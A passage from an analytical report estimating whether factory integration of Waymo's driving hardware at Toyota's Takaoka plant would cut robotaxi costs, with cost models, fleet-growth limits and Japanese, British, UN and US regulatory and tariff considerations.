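The most specific argument for a saving came from TecStudio on the day of the announcement. It wrote that building the car with Waymo's system on Toyota's line may eliminate redundant labour, custom brackets and secondary transport, and possibly reduce Waymo's costs. TecStudio printed this as a quotation from the announcement, but neither company's text contains the sentence.

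TecStudio cites The Verge, an American technology site, as its source. The reasoning is therefore most likely an inference that The Verge drew in October 2026 and that TecStudio rewrote as a company statement. The inference is sensible, since upfitting does involve all three expenses, but it doesn't include an amount.

Sam Abuelsamid predicted lower operating costs in Automotive News Europe's *Toyota and Waymo tie-up could reshape the self-driving tech landscape* (2025). Those savings would come from licensing Waymo's technology, not from the choice of plant, so they aren't evidence that installing the Waymo Driver at Takaoka would save money either.

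### A formula for the cost of a car

The cost of a robotaxi that is ready for its first passenger has eight parts:

**cost per car = base vehicle + self-driving hardware + installation labour + discarded or duplicated parts + transport + tied-up capital + commissioning + (fixed plant cost ÷ number of cars)**

Tied-up capital is the cost of having money invested in a car before it earns revenue. Fixed plant cost covers buildings, tools and calibration stations, which cost about the same whether the plant equips ten cars or ten thousand. The formula leaves out developing software and validating a new model because Waymo pays for those with either method.

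| Term | Can factory integration change it? |
|---|---|
| Base vehicle | Hardly, since it is the same bZ4X |
| Self-driving hardware | No, the car needs the same sensors and computer |
| Installation labour | Yes, because nobody has to open and close a finished car |
| Discarded or duplicated parts | Yes, for example standard bumpers and adapter brackets |
| Transport | Yes, by the length of the trip to the upfitting site |
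| Tied-up capital | Yes, if cars wait for less time |
| Commissioning | Very little |
| Fixed plant cost per car | Yes, but it could go up or down |

The top two terms are probably the largest, and factory integration hardly affects them. Changes to commissioning would save little because Waymo has already made it short at Mesa.

### What do Waymo's cars cost now?

Waymo keeps its costs secret, so the available figures are estimates by analysts, investors and journalists. They disagree widely, especially about the hardware.

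Sherwood News estimates that the Ojai costs roughly $125,000. That figure combines the price of a similar Zeekr, around $38,000, with about $85,000 for the sixth-generation system, based on earlier Morgan Stanley estimates. Sherwood News puts the I-PACE at around $75,000 for the base car and another $120,000 to $130,000 to equip it.

In March 2026, the investor Gary Black estimated a much lower cost for the Ojai. His breakdown, as reposted by Gary Black Tracker (2026), is $40,000 for the van, $10,000 for the sensors, $14,000 for the computer, and $10,000 for integration and shipping. The total is $74,000, which Black rounds to $75,000.

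Several outlets give an even lower figure for the hardware. Electrek expects the sixth-generation system to add less than $20,000 to the cost of the vehicle, a reduction of more than half. New Mobility News' *Waymo scales up its driverless cars with cheaper hardware* attributes the under-$20,000 figure to Waymo. Part of the reduction comes from using fewer than half as many cameras as before, according to Waymo (2026).

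| Car and source | Base vehicle | Hardware | Integration and shipping | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-PACE, Sherwood News | $75,000 | $120,000–130,000 | No separate figure | None |
| I-PACE, Black (March 2026) | $75,000 | $100,000–125,000 | No separate figure | $150,000–200,000 or more |
| Ojai, Sherwood News | $38,000 | $85,000 | No separate figure | About $125,000 |
| Ojai, Black (March 2026) | $40,000 | $24,000 | $10,000 | About $75,000 |
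| Ojai, The Next Web (May 2026) | $38,000 | Under $20,000 | No separate figure | About $125,000 |

In the last row, a $38,000 van and $20,000 of hardware come to $58,000, which leaves $67,000 of The Next Web's total unexplained. The American tariff on Chinese cars would explain some of the gap, and installation labour could explain some too, but not most of it. At an assumed $60 an hour, including overheads, $67,000 would buy more than 1,100 hours of work on every car. At Mesa's estimated average of eight or nine cars a day, that would take almost 1,200 people working eight-hour shifts, but Waymo has spoken only of "hundreds of jobs".

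More likely, the two figures come from different times and include different things. Morgan Stanley's $85,000 may predate the cheaper hardware, and the $20,000 may cover only the parts. Black's total is the more useful starting point here because it's at least consistent with the lower hardware price, although Black hasn't explained where the individual amounts come from.

Retail prices are also a poor guide to what Waymo pays. According to a post on longform.social, Waymo paid about $50,000 each for Jaguars that normally cost roughly $70,000, because it bought thousands of them. A discount like that would explain why Black's range for a complete I-PACE starts at $150,000, when the listed parts add up to at least $175,000. For the bZ4X, the calculations below use an assumed base price of $40,000, close to the estimates for the Ojai. The real price depends on an unpublished contract between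 Toyota and Waymo, and on how much Toyota charges for the backup systems and automatic doors.

### The $75,000 gap between the Ojai and the I-PACE

The largest saving in the coverage of Waymo's cars is The Next Web's report that an Ojai costs roughly $75,000 less to produce than an I-PACE. It subtracts one Morgan Stanley total, $125,000, from another, about $200,000. The amounts in Sherwood News lead to nearly the same result and show what lies behind it:

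- **Cheaper base vehicle:** $75,000 − $38,000 = $37,000
- **Cheaper hardware:** $120,000 to $130,000 − $85,000 = $35,000 to $45,000
- **Total gap:** $72,000 to $82,000

About half the gap therefore comes from replacing a luxury car with a plainer van, and the rest from the simpler Waymo Driver. None of it comes from moving the installation, because Waymo installs the Driver in both models. If Waymo paid only $50,000 for each Jaguar, the gap would be about $50,000.

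A bZ4X robotaxi will probably also cost far less than an I-PACE, for the same reasons, but that difference isn't due to Takaoka. The saving from Takaoka is the difference in cost between a bZ4X that Toyota equips there and an identical one that someone else equips elsewhere.

### How much could Takaoka save?

The saving per car depends a good deal on where the Waymo Driver would otherwise be installed. Waymo's existing plant is in Arizona, so a car for Tokyo would have to cross the Pacific twice. But Waymo could avoid both crossings without installing the Driver at the assembly plant, by opening an upfitting workshop a short drive from Takaoka.

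Labour is the hardest saving to estimate. The number of staff at Mesa gives a rough upper limit. If 200 people work eight hours a day to equip eight or nine cars, each car takes about 190 hours, or $11,000 at $60 an hour. That is close to Black's $10,000 for integration and shipping together. But those hours include building the roof units, installing them and testing the car, and Takaoka would still have to do nearly all of that work. The example below assumes that 20 of the 190 hours are for taking the car apart and putting it back together.

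All the amounts are assumptions:

| Saving per car | Compared with a workshop near Takaoka | Compared with Mesa |
|---|---|---|
| 20 hours of labour at $60 | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| Discarded parts and adapter brackets | $500 | $500 |
| Transport of the car | $200 | $3,500 |
| Tied-up capital, with 15 or 40 fewer days of waiting | $130 | $350 |
| Commissioning | $0 | $0 |
| Extra cost of sending the hardware to Japan | $0 | −$500 |
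| **Total** | **$2,030** | **$5,050** |

Ocean freight accounts for most of the difference between the columns. A Japanese workshop would save that too, so factory integration itself saves only about $2,000. Doubling the labour to 40 hours would raise the totals to about $3,200 and $6,200.

If Black's figures for hardware, integration and shipping also applied to a $40,000 bZ4X, an upfitted car would cost about $74,000. Saving $2,000 would cut that by 3%, and saving $5,000 would cut it by 7%. Saving the full $10,000 would require eliminating all integration and shipping costs, including the cost of attaching the sensors. The examples that follow still use $10,000 as a generous case, partly because it is easy to scale.

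Waymo might not receive all of the saving, because Toyota will want to recover its spending on the plant and can do so through the price of the finished car. If a robotaxi costs $5,000 less to produce and Toyota keeps half of that, Waymo saves $2,500 per car.

### How many cars would pay for the plant changes?

Suppose Toyota spends $50 million on changes to Takaoka and saves $10,000 on each robotaxi:

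**break-even volume = cost of plant changes ÷ saving per car = $50 million ÷ $10,000 = 5,000 cars**

The net saving per car is the gross saving minus that car's share of the cost of the plant changes. It varies greatly with volume, as the table shows for totals of 1,000 and 20,000 cars.

| Plant changes | Saving per car | Break-even volume | Net saving per car, 1,000 cars | Net saving per car, 20,000 cars |
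|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $10,000 | 5,000 | −$40,000 | $7,500 |
| $50 million | $5,000 | 10,000 | −$45,000 | $2,500 |
| $50 million | $2,000 | 25,000 | −$48,000 | −$500 |
| $5 million | $10,000 | 500 | $5,000 | $9,750 |
| $5 million | $5,000 | 1,000 | $0 | $4,750 |
| $5 million | $2,000 | 2,500 | −$3,000 | $1,750 |

With 1,000 cars, the cost of the plant changes matters far more than the saving on each car, which is another reason to expect Toyota to start with a modest side area. A workshop with a few calibration stations might cost about $5 million, while a substantial change to the main line might cost about $50 million. The cost can go higher still, as GM invested more than $100 million in two plants for Cruise. With 100 cars, the fleet size Waymo has mentioned for Tokyo, the plant changes would lose money in every row of the table, because even $5 million comes to $50,000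 a car.

The simple formula also ignores interest and the time it takes to build the cars. If Takaoka equips 2,000 robotaxis and saves $20 million a year, interest at 8% raises the break-even volume for the $50 million investment from 5,000 cars to about 5,800. The volume could rise further if Waymo changes its hardware after two years and Toyota has to replace the tools, because the first set would have saved only $40 million of its $50 million cost.

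If Waymo would otherwise have to spend $20 million on a workshop in Japan, using Takaoka would cost only $30 million more, which a saving of $10,000 a car would recover after 3,000 cars. Spare capacity at Mesa would weaken the case for Takaoka, because Waymo has already paid for the equipment there, and sending cars elsewhere would spread the building's rent and other fixed costs over fewer cars. Assembly Magazine puts Mesa's capacity at thousands of cars a year, while Waymo has said tens of thousands. If the plant had $50 million of fixed costs to recover over five years, that would add $5,000 to the cost of each car at 2,000 cars a year, but only $500 at 20,000.

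Disruption to Toyota's other production could also wipe out the saving. Stopping Line 1 for half an hour would mean losing about 13 cars at its estimated pace. If Toyota loses $3,000 of profit on each, one such stop a week would reduce its profit by nearly $2 million over 50 weeks. Spread over 1,000 robotaxis, that is $1,950 each, almost all of the saving from installing at the plant instead of a nearby workshop. Toyota could make up some of the lost cars with overtime, so this is a pessimistic case.

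### Money tied up in waiting cars

A base vehicle costs money while it sits on a ship or in a car park, because Waymo has paid for it and can't yet use it. Suppose Waymo buys 10,000 base vehicles a year at $40,000 each and factory integration cuts the average wait from 60 days to 20:

- **Cars waiting at any time, before:** 10,000 × 60 ÷ 365 = 1,644
- **Cars waiting at any time, after:** 10,000 × 20 ÷ 365 = 548
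- **Money released:** 1,096 cars × $40,000 = about $43.8 million
- **Interest saved at 8%:** $3.5 million a year, or about $350 per car

Waymo frees up the $43.8 million for other uses only once, so the yearly benefit is the interest on that money. At 5% the benefit falls to about $220 per car, and at 12% it rises to about $525. Waymo is unlikely to choose where to equip its cars based on either amount, since it has just raised $21 billion in equity and debt.

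Longer waits, like those of the last I-PACEs, cost more. A full year's wait for a $50,000 car costs $4,000 at 8%. But upfitting wasn't the main cause of the I-PACEs' wait. Jaguar was ending the model, so Waymo had to take the cars while it could. If Jaguar had installed the hardware itself, Waymo would have had to either buy fewer cars or own finished robotaxis before it needed them.

Factory integration can make delays after production more expensive. A finished robotaxi worth $75,000 that waits 60 days for a permit costs about $990 in interest, compared with $530 for a $40,000 base vehicle. With upfitting, Waymo can wait to buy the sensors until it knows it can use the car, whereas an integrated plant has to install them as it builds the car.

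### The saving per mile

A robotaxi earns its money back over hundreds of thousands of miles, so even a large saving on the car becomes a small one on each trip. If the car lasts 300,000 miles:

**$10,000 ÷ 300,000 miles = 3.3 cents per mile**

That is 17 cents on a five-mile ride. Of the more likely savings, $5,000 per car comes to 1.7 cents per mile, or about 8 cents for the ride, and $2,000 comes to 0.7 cents per mile, or about 3 cents.

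According to Webull (2025), Morgan Stanley estimated in December 2025 that Waymo cost about $1.43 per mile to operate and that its newer vehicles could lower this to between $0.99 and $1.08. Saving 3.3 cents per mile would cut that lower cost by a little over 3%. Morgan Stanley put Tesla's cost at $0.81 per mile, so saving the full $10,000 per car would close less than a fifth of the remaining gap.

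The $75,000 gap between the Ojai and the I-PACE would come to 25 cents per mile over the same distance. Morgan Stanley expected the new vehicles to save 35 to 44 cents per mile in total, partly because the base cars were cheaper. A less expensive car with simpler hardware could account for more than half of that saving, and moving the installation would save much less.

A $10,000 saving is worth more per mile if the car has a shorter life. An estimate of robotaxi costs by the website Live in the Future spreads the price of the car over four years and assumes 120 miles a day. At that rate the car would drive about 175,000 miles, and the saving would be worth 5.7 cents per mile. Over 500,000 miles it would be worth 2 cents. Empty trips raise the saving per paid mile, because passengers pay only for the miles they ride. If a third of a car's 300,000 miles are empty, $10,000 is worth 5 cents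 per paid mile.

### Cleaning, charging and the other costs of a ride

Besides the car's price, the cost of a ride includes cleaning the cabin, charging the battery, running the depot where both happen, and remote assistance, in which staff can advise a car from a distance when its software has low confidence in what to do next. No reliable public figures exist for what Waymo spends on these services, so the amounts below are illustrative, except for the insurance figure, which comes from Live in the Future. The amounts assume 120 miles a day, also from Live in the Future.

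| Cost | Assumption | Cents per mile |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance | $8,000 a year | 18.3 |
| Remote assistance | One worker at $30 an hour for every 20 cars, ten hours a day | 12.5 |
| Cleaning | $10 a day | 8.3 |
| Depot | $250 a month per car | 6.8 |
| Charging | 37 kWh a day at 15 cents per kWh | 4.6 |

Together these come to about 50 cents per mile, 15 times what a $10,000 saving on the car is worth. Small improvements in daily operations could easily save more than the choice of plant. If each remote worker could look after 28 cars instead of 20, Waymo would save 3.6 cents per mile, slightly more than it would by taking $10,000 off the car. Cutting the cleaning bill from $10 a day to $8 would save as much as taking $5,000 off the car.

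The post on longform.social cites independent estimates that a $20 ride may cost Waymo $50 to $100 once all its costs are included. That is hard to reconcile with the much lower figure of $1.43 per mile unless the estimates include a large share of research and other company-wide spending. In either case, 17 cents is a small part of the cost.

Factory integration could have a larger effect on these costs by making the cars more reliable. Workers can install a harness in an open car without disturbing finished trim, so it may develop fewer faults than one added later. Suppose a robotaxi drives 80 paid miles a day at $2.50 a mile, earning $200. Avoiding 25 days in the repair shop over its life would bring in another $5,000 in fares, as much as the production saving compared with Mesa, though running the car on those days would add some costs. At 120 total miles a day, a 300,000-mile life lasts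 almost seven years, so the car would need to avoid fewer than four repair days a year. Toyota and Waymo will need to run the bZ4X for some time before they know whether it spends less time in repair than the upfitted cars.

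## What limits how many cars can enter service?

Before a robotaxi can earn money, it needs a base vehicle, self-driving hardware, installation and commissioning, legal approval, a staffed depot, and riders. Whichever of these is in shortest supply limits how fast the fleet can grow. Factory integration can speed up installation, but this helps the fleet grow faster only while installation is the limit.

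### When a faster plant adds nothing

Suppose Waymo could add cars at the following rates. All the numbers are assumptions.

| What the car needs | Cars a month |
|---|---|
| Base vehicle | 1,500 |
| Self-driving hardware | 1,200 |
| Installation and commissioning | 800 |
| Legal approval | 1,000 |
| Depots and operators | 500 |
| Riders | 700 |

The fleet grows by 500 cars a month because the depots can't take more. A new plant that doubled the installation rate to 1,600 cars a month would not increase that growth.

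Running the new plant at full speed would make the backlog of finished cars that can't enter service grow faster. At the original installation rate, the backlog grows by 300 cars a month. With the new plant, installation rises to 1,200 cars a month, the most the hardware supply allows, and the backlog grows by 700 a month. After a year, 8,400 robotaxis would be parked. At an estimated $74,000 per upfitted bZ4X, they would tie up about $620 million. Waymo would slow the plant long before then, but it would already have paid for capacity it couldn't use.

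The plant becomes useful once the other limits rise. If Waymo opens enough depots for 1,000 new cars a month and finds riders for them, installation limits growth to 800 cars a month. Doubling installation capacity would then let the fleet grow by 1,000 a month.

Legal approval doesn't quite fit the table, because it often sets a limit that faster production can't raise. Until a city's regulators approve the service, no driverless taxis can operate there, however many cars are waiting. After approval, regulators may still cap the total, and a faster plant would only reach that cap sooner.

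### Waymo's fleet and its target for 2027

Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) gives a slightly higher count of 4,000 to 4,500. Waymo also wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026, according to *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf). These targets come from people familiar with the plans, and Waymo has not announced them.

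They imply a steep increase in the daily rate:

- **Mesa's estimated average until June 2026:** eight or nine cars a day
- **To reach 8,000 by the end of 2026:** 4,000 cars ÷ 50 working days = 80 a day
- **To go from 8,000 to 20,000 during 2027:** 12,000 cars ÷ 250 working days = 48 a day

Eighty vehicles a day is the lowest rate consistent with Mesa's stated full capacity. The plant would have had to reach that rate almost immediately in October, which seems unlikely. The target may include base vehicles that don't have their hardware yet. The 2027 rate looks more realistic, though it is more than five times Mesa's earlier average.

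Money is probably not the obstacle. At $75,000 each, 16,000 more cars would cost $1.2 billion, and Waymo plans to put part of the $5 billion it has just borrowed toward that.

The present fleet is concentrated in a few places. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 1 September 2026) reproduces Bloomberg's estimates for each city, most of which are minimums.

| City | Cars | Service area (km²) | Cars per 100 km² |
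|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 1,200 | 860 | 140 |
| Los Angeles | 900 | 310 | 290 |
| Phoenix | 500 | 900 | 56 |
| Austin | 300 | 390 | 77 |
| Atlanta | 200 | 260 | 77 |
| Miami | 200 | 260 | 77 |
| Nashville | 100 | 155 | 65 |
| Dallas | 100 | 130 | 77 |
| Orlando | 50 | 150 | 33 |
| Houston | 50 | 130 | 38 |

These ten fleets total at least 3,600 cars, and the newest cities have only dozens each. Waymo and its partners plan a fleet of 100 cars for Tokyo, which would be about as large as the fleet in Nashville or Dallas but would serve a far bigger city.

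Waymo is in 15 American cities, is preparing about a dozen more, and plans to enter ten countries abroad. In its September statement on Tokyo, it reported more than half a million trips a week. It had given the same round number in March, when it was in only 10 cities, so the figure is a poor measure of growth since then.

### The Hyundai order and what Takaoka would add

Base vehicles shouldn't be scarce if Hyundai delivers what it has promised. On 17 September 2026, its chief executive, José Muñoz, said that Hyundai would build "tens of thousands" of Ioniq 5 robotaxis for Waymo. Neither company had said how many cars were planned since they announced the partnership in 2024, according to *现代汽车为Waymo造车* (2026), an article on the Chinese finance site JRJ. S&P Global's report of 50,000 cars by 2028 is consistent with Muñoz's statement, but he did not confirm it.

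If regular deliveries start in December 2026 and "by 2028" means the end of that year, 50,000 cars over 25 months comes to 2,000 a month. At that rate, Hyundai would deliver 24,000 cars in 2027, twice the number Waymo needs to go from 8,000 to 20,000. Deliveries will probably start slowly and speed up, but an average of 1,000 a month in 2027 would be enough. JRJ points out that the business depends on Waymo expanding on schedule.

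The Mesa plant may struggle to equip 2,000 Ioniq 5s a month. It would have to finish 96 every working day, which is more than the lowest reading of its stated capacity, and it also has to equip the Ojais. This is the most plausible case in which installation limits how fast Waymo's whole fleet grows, and in which a second site would help.

Takaoka won't be that site in 2027, when Toyota and Waymo plan only to start testing the bZ4X. It could be later, on a modest scale. If each car takes six hours of labour, as assumed earlier, one four-person team could equip 1,250 cars a year, about a tenth of what Waymo needs to add in 2027.

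Cars fitted at Takaoka would draw on the same supply of Waymo hardware as the cars in Mesa. Adding 16,000 cars with the sixth-generation Waymo Driver takes 208,000 cameras, 96,000 radars, 64,000 lidars and, if every computer has two, 32,000 of Waymo's custom chips. If the suppliers can't make more than that, each set that Waymo ships to Japan leaves one fewer for Mesa, and the fleet ends up the same size. Takaoka adds cars to the total only when Waymo has more hardware than Mesa can install.

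The bZ4X's more certain benefit is variety. It comes from a different company and country than the Ioniq 5 and the Ojai, so one strike, recall or trade dispute is less likely to stop all of Waymo's supply. It also comes with the steering wheel on the right, which matters for Japan and Britain.

### Depots, remote staff and riders

Every car needs somewhere to charge and a crew to clean it. At 37 kWh a day each, 16,000 more cars would use about 590,000 kWh a day. A charger that supplies an average of 50 kW for 12 hours a day provides 600 kWh, so Waymo would need nearly 1,000 more chargers. It also has to find land, usually in or near expensive cities, and wait for the local utility to connect each site.

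Expansion also requires more remote operators, as Stumpf notes. At one operator for every 20 cars, the ratio assumed in the earlier cost estimate, Waymo would need 800 more on duty at busy times. It can hire and train them faster than it can build a depot, and better software should let each operator look after more cars.

Rider demand is harder to predict. California's regulator publishes the best data, and *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September 2026, a record after a slow summer. That is about 51,000 rides a day, or about 24 for each of the roughly 2,100 cars that Bloomberg counted in San Francisco and Los Angeles. The true average is probably a little lower, since those counts are minimums and Waymo also has some cars in San Diego.

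To keep 20,000 cars that busy, Waymo would need 3.4 million rides a week, more than six times as many as the company claimed in September. New cities and larger service areas should supply many of them. In late October, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles (about 650 km²) across five cities it already served. That month it also opened its service to everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, where it had been letting riders in gradually. When Waymo limits who can use its app, it presumably has too few cars to meet demand, at least in a new city.

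In California the evidence is more mixed. Waymo's cars drive nearly half their miles there without a passenger, according to Hubbard. Some empty driving is unavoidable, because a car has to reach its next passenger and return to the depot. Adding cars would shorten the trips to pick up passengers, but with the same number of riders, some cars would spend longer waiting or circling. If the empty share keeps rising as the fleet grows, rider demand will limit growth in the older cities more than the supply of cars does. Waymo will then have to send most new vehicles elsewhere, which makes its progress abroad more important.

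### What a driverless taxi needs in Japan

Japan regulates the car and its operation under separate laws. The Road Transport Vehicle Act covers the car. Since 2020, the Act has treated the self-driving system as a regulated part of the vehicle, like the brakes, and the transport ministry checks the system against national safety standards. The ministry also sets the conditions under which the system may drive, which can include particular roads, a maximum speed or a type of weather.

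Since April 2023, the Road Traffic Act has let companies apply to run cars with no driver. They apply to the prefecture's public safety commission, which oversees the local police. The application must include a plan for where the cars will run, who will supervise them and how staff will respond to an accident. The commission consults the transport ministry and the heads of the local municipalities before it decides. The first permit went to a small shuttle in the town of Eiheiji in May 2023. Running a taxi in traffic across central Tokyo is much harder than running that shuttle, which travelled at up to 12 km/h along a former railway line.

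Carrying paying passengers also requires a transport licence, which is one reason for Waymo to work with Nihon Kotsu, Japan's largest taxi operator, instead of launching a service on its own as it has in several American cities.

The tests began with little automation. In December 2024, the plan was for Nihon Kotsu's drivers to drive Jaguar I-Paces manually through areas such as Minato and Shinjuku to collect data for the Waymo Driver, according to asiae.co.kr's *Google Waymo Robotaxi Enters Japan*. Cars have been on public roads in seven Tokyo wards since April 2025. By September 2026 they were driving themselves, but still with a Nihon Kotsu driver on board, according to News On Japan's *Japan Aims to Launch First Fully Driverless Taxis in 2027*. Waymo has not yet removed that driver, which is the step that matters most for the permits.

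Waymo, GO and Nihon Kotsu announced on 14 September 2026 that they had agreed to prepare for a commercial launch in 2027. Huanqiu's *Waymo宣布拟2027年在东京落地无人驾驶网约车服务* (2026) describes how they will divide the work. GO will deal with the taxi operators and design the service. Waymo will provide the driving technology and fleet management systems. Nihon Kotsu will run the depots, handle daily operations and help customers. Passengers will be able to order a car through GO's app or Waymo's.

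GO's president, Hiroshi Nakajima, said they would launch "as a full commercial service", so passengers will probably have to pay from the start. According to the statement, the partners are working with government ministries to obtain the permits and licences, so they didn't have all of them in September.

One small team could equip the roughly 100 cars planned for Tokyo in 2027 in about a month, so the plant can't be what limits the number in service that year. Approvals and validation will probably take much longer. The bZ4X would need its own vehicle approval even if the I-Pace already had one, because the ministry assesses the system as part of a particular car. Waymo can reuse what its software has learned about Tokyo's streets, but it has to show again that the steering, brakes and backup systems respond correctly in the bZ4X.

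### Does it matter who installed the hardware?

A self-driving system in Japan must meet the same safety standard whether a carmaker or an upfitter installs it, but the procedure can differ, and it differs more as the number of cars grows.

A carmaker normally obtains a type designation for a mass-produced model. The ministry examines sample cars and the maker's quality control, and the maker's own final inspection then replaces a government inspection of each new car. If Toyota obtained a designation for the bZ4X with the Waymo Driver already installed, the designation could cover every identical robotaxi from Takaoka. A company that alters a finished car's structure or major systems generally has to present that car for inspection.

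Inspection time hardly matters for 100 cars. If each inspection took half a day, one lane could finish them in 50 working days. Inspecting 10,000 cars a year would take 20 lanes, which would give an upfitter a strong reason to seek an approval covering the whole series. Factory integration could therefore remove a legal bottleneck, but only at volumes that nobody has announced for Japan.

A type designation also covers only a defined design, so Waymo might need a new approval when it moves a sensor or changes the computer. Japan also requires permission for software updates that alter how an approved car drives, and Waymo updates its software often. Toyota may prefer individual inspections for the first test cars, since they leave more freedom to make changes. It has not said which route it will use.

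In the United States, by contrast, a carmaker certifies that its vehicles meet federal safety standards, without needing government approval beforehand. A company that makes significant changes to a certified car before its first sale must certify that the altered car still complies. These rules suit upfitting, and they may be one reason Waymo could equip thousands of I-Paces without much help from Jaguar's factory.

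### London and the right-hand-drive market

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives Britain two routes to a driverless taxi service. Under the complete system, the government will have to authorise the self-driving vehicle, and a licensed operator will be responsible for a car that has no driver. Ministers expect it to be ready in the second half of 2027.

Until then, a company can use a permit for automated passenger services. The government decided to bring this part of the law forward to spring 2026 so that pilots could begin earlier. The transport secretary grants the permit, but if the service resembles a taxi or minicab, the local licensing authority (Transport for London in London) must also consent. The permit replaces the ordinary taxi and minicab rules for that service. The government must also consider what could be learned from the service about designing such services for older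 and disabled people. The bZ4X's automatic doors could count in its favour, though wheelchair users may need more than automatic doors.

The Act covers vehicles "designed or adapted" to drive themselves, so a modified car can qualify as well as a factory-built one. The car must separately meet British vehicle standards before anyone can register it. As in Japan, a carmaker can get one approval for a whole series, while a small number of altered cars can go through individual approval.

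Waymo announced in October 2025 that it planned to offer driverless rides in London in 2026. A year later, Herger still listed England among the countries where the company was planning to expand. If the London launch happens close to the original schedule, the bZ4X will arrive too late for it, because Waymo and Toyota plan to send the car to Britain only after 2027.

The steering wheel's position matters even in a car that drives itself, because people still drive these cars during testing and a depot worker may have to move one by hand. The headlights also have to dip towards the kerb, which is on the left in Britain and Japan, to avoid dazzling oncoming drivers. Taxis for London and Tokyo can therefore have the same steering wheel position and headlights. Much of what the software learns about driving on the left in one city should also apply in the other, although the signs, markings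 and habits of other drivers differ.

Singapore, another country on Herger's list, also drives on the left, so three of the ten foreign markets Waymo is planning could use the same right-hand-drive bZ4X. Jaguar no longer makes the I-Pace, so Waymo can't order more right-hand-drive cars of the model it has tested in Tokyo. Hyundai's Ioniq 5 is another possible replacement. Hyundai sells a right-hand-drive version in Britain and Japan, and Muñoz has spoken of export markets for the company's robotaxis, according to Choi. But the Georgia plant that builds Waymo's Ioniq 5s mainly serves North America, so Hyundai would have to add a right-hand-drive version there or build those cars in South Korea.

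### The United Nations regulation

Toyota exports ordinary cars from Japan to Britain without repeating every safety test because both countries belong to a 1958 United Nations agreement. Its members accept each other's approvals for parts and systems that UN regulations cover. Until now, no UN regulation has covered a car that does all the driving in a city. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, covers roads such as motorways and assumes that a driver can take over.

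A UN working party approved a draft regulation on automated driving systems in January 2026 and sent it to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, which scheduled a vote for June. New regulations usually take effect about seven months after adoption. If the forum adopted this one in June, it should apply from around January 2027, before Toyota plans to send any bZ4X robotaxis abroad.

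The draft regulation requires the manufacturer to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. The authorities also audit how the company manages safety, test the car on tracks and roads, and receive reports on how it performs in service. Toyota and Waymo could then submit one body of evidence to the Japanese authorities and use the resulting approval in Britain and other countries that apply the regulation.

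A Japanese approval under the 1958 agreement would help most with the vehicle itself. London could still refuse a permit to operate, and Waymo would still have to show that its car obeys British traffic law. The approval would not allow Toyota to sell the car in the United States, which isn't a member of the agreement.

The regulation should suit factory integration slightly better than upfitting. Approval under the UN system depends partly on evidence that every car will match the approved design, and Toyota already has to provide this for its ordinary models. An upfitter could provide it too, but would need records from both its own site and the carmaker's. This is an inference from how the approval system works, as neither company has commented on the comparison.

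Popa reports that the EU-wide approval route for driverless cars allows only 1,500 a year. France, Germany, Spain and the Netherlands are on Waymo's list, and the company could probably use national rules instead in some of them. Without those rules, a plant that could equip 10,000 robotaxis a year would be no more useful for the EU than one that could equip 1,500.

### American tariffs and the rule on Chinese technology

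The United States cut its tariff on Japanese-built cars to 15% in September 2025, from 27.5%. American tariffs have changed often since then, so the rate could be different by the time Toyota has robotaxis to export. At 15%, the place where someone installs the Waymo Driver makes a noticeable difference. Using the earlier assumptions of $40,000 for the base vehicle and $24,000 for the hardware:

- **Equipped at Takaoka:** ($40,000 + $24,000) × 15% = $9,600
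- **Equipped in Mesa:** $40,000 × 15% = $6,000
- **Extra tariff for the finished robotaxi:** $3,600

This is more than the roughly $2,000 that factory integration might save compared with a nearby workshop. The car would cross the Pacific only once either way, since Mesa is already on the route to American customers. Unless Waymo could claim relief for American-made parts inside the car, factory integration would probably make a bZ4X for Phoenix more expensive. Factory integration is much better suited to cars that will operate in Japan or Britain.

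Chinese cars face a far higher tariff of 100%, which would add $40,000 to the cost of importing a $40,000 Ojai. Even a stripped-down van valued at $20,000 would incur another $20,000. A separate 25% tariff on most imported cars can also apply.

The Commerce Department's rule on connected vehicles is a greater risk to the Ojai than the tariff, because Waymo can't pay to avoid it. The rule took effect in March 2025. It bans driving software with ties to China or Russia in new cars from the 2027 model year, and extends the ban to hardware that links cars to outside networks from the 2030 model year. Carmakers under Chinese control also can't sell new connected cars in the United States from the 2027 model year, even if they build them there.

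The Ojai stays within these limits because Waymo adds the electronics in Arizona. This seems to depend on the government treating Zeekr as the supplier of a bare vehicle and Waymo as the company that makes it a connected one. If Congress or the Commerce Department extended the rule to the vehicle itself, Waymo might be unable to use its newest model in American cities.

Toyota is a Japanese company, so its cars would avoid that problem, though it would still have to check that no Chinese supplier had provided the banned software or connectivity parts. This suggests that the bZ4X would be a useful replacement for the Ojai if the US government tightened its policy. However, neither company has said that American trade rules influenced the choice of Toyota, and the October announcement doesn't name the United States as a market.

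The Ioniq 5 would also be the more obvious replacement. Hyundai builds it in Georgia, so finished cars incur no import tariff, and the company has already promised Waymo tens of thousands. The bZ4X would be worth importing mainly if Hyundai fell behind or if Waymo wanted a second model in case of a recall. American rules don't directly affect which cars Waymo can use in Tokyo or London, so it could use Ojais there if Zeekr made a suitable version and the local authorities approved it.
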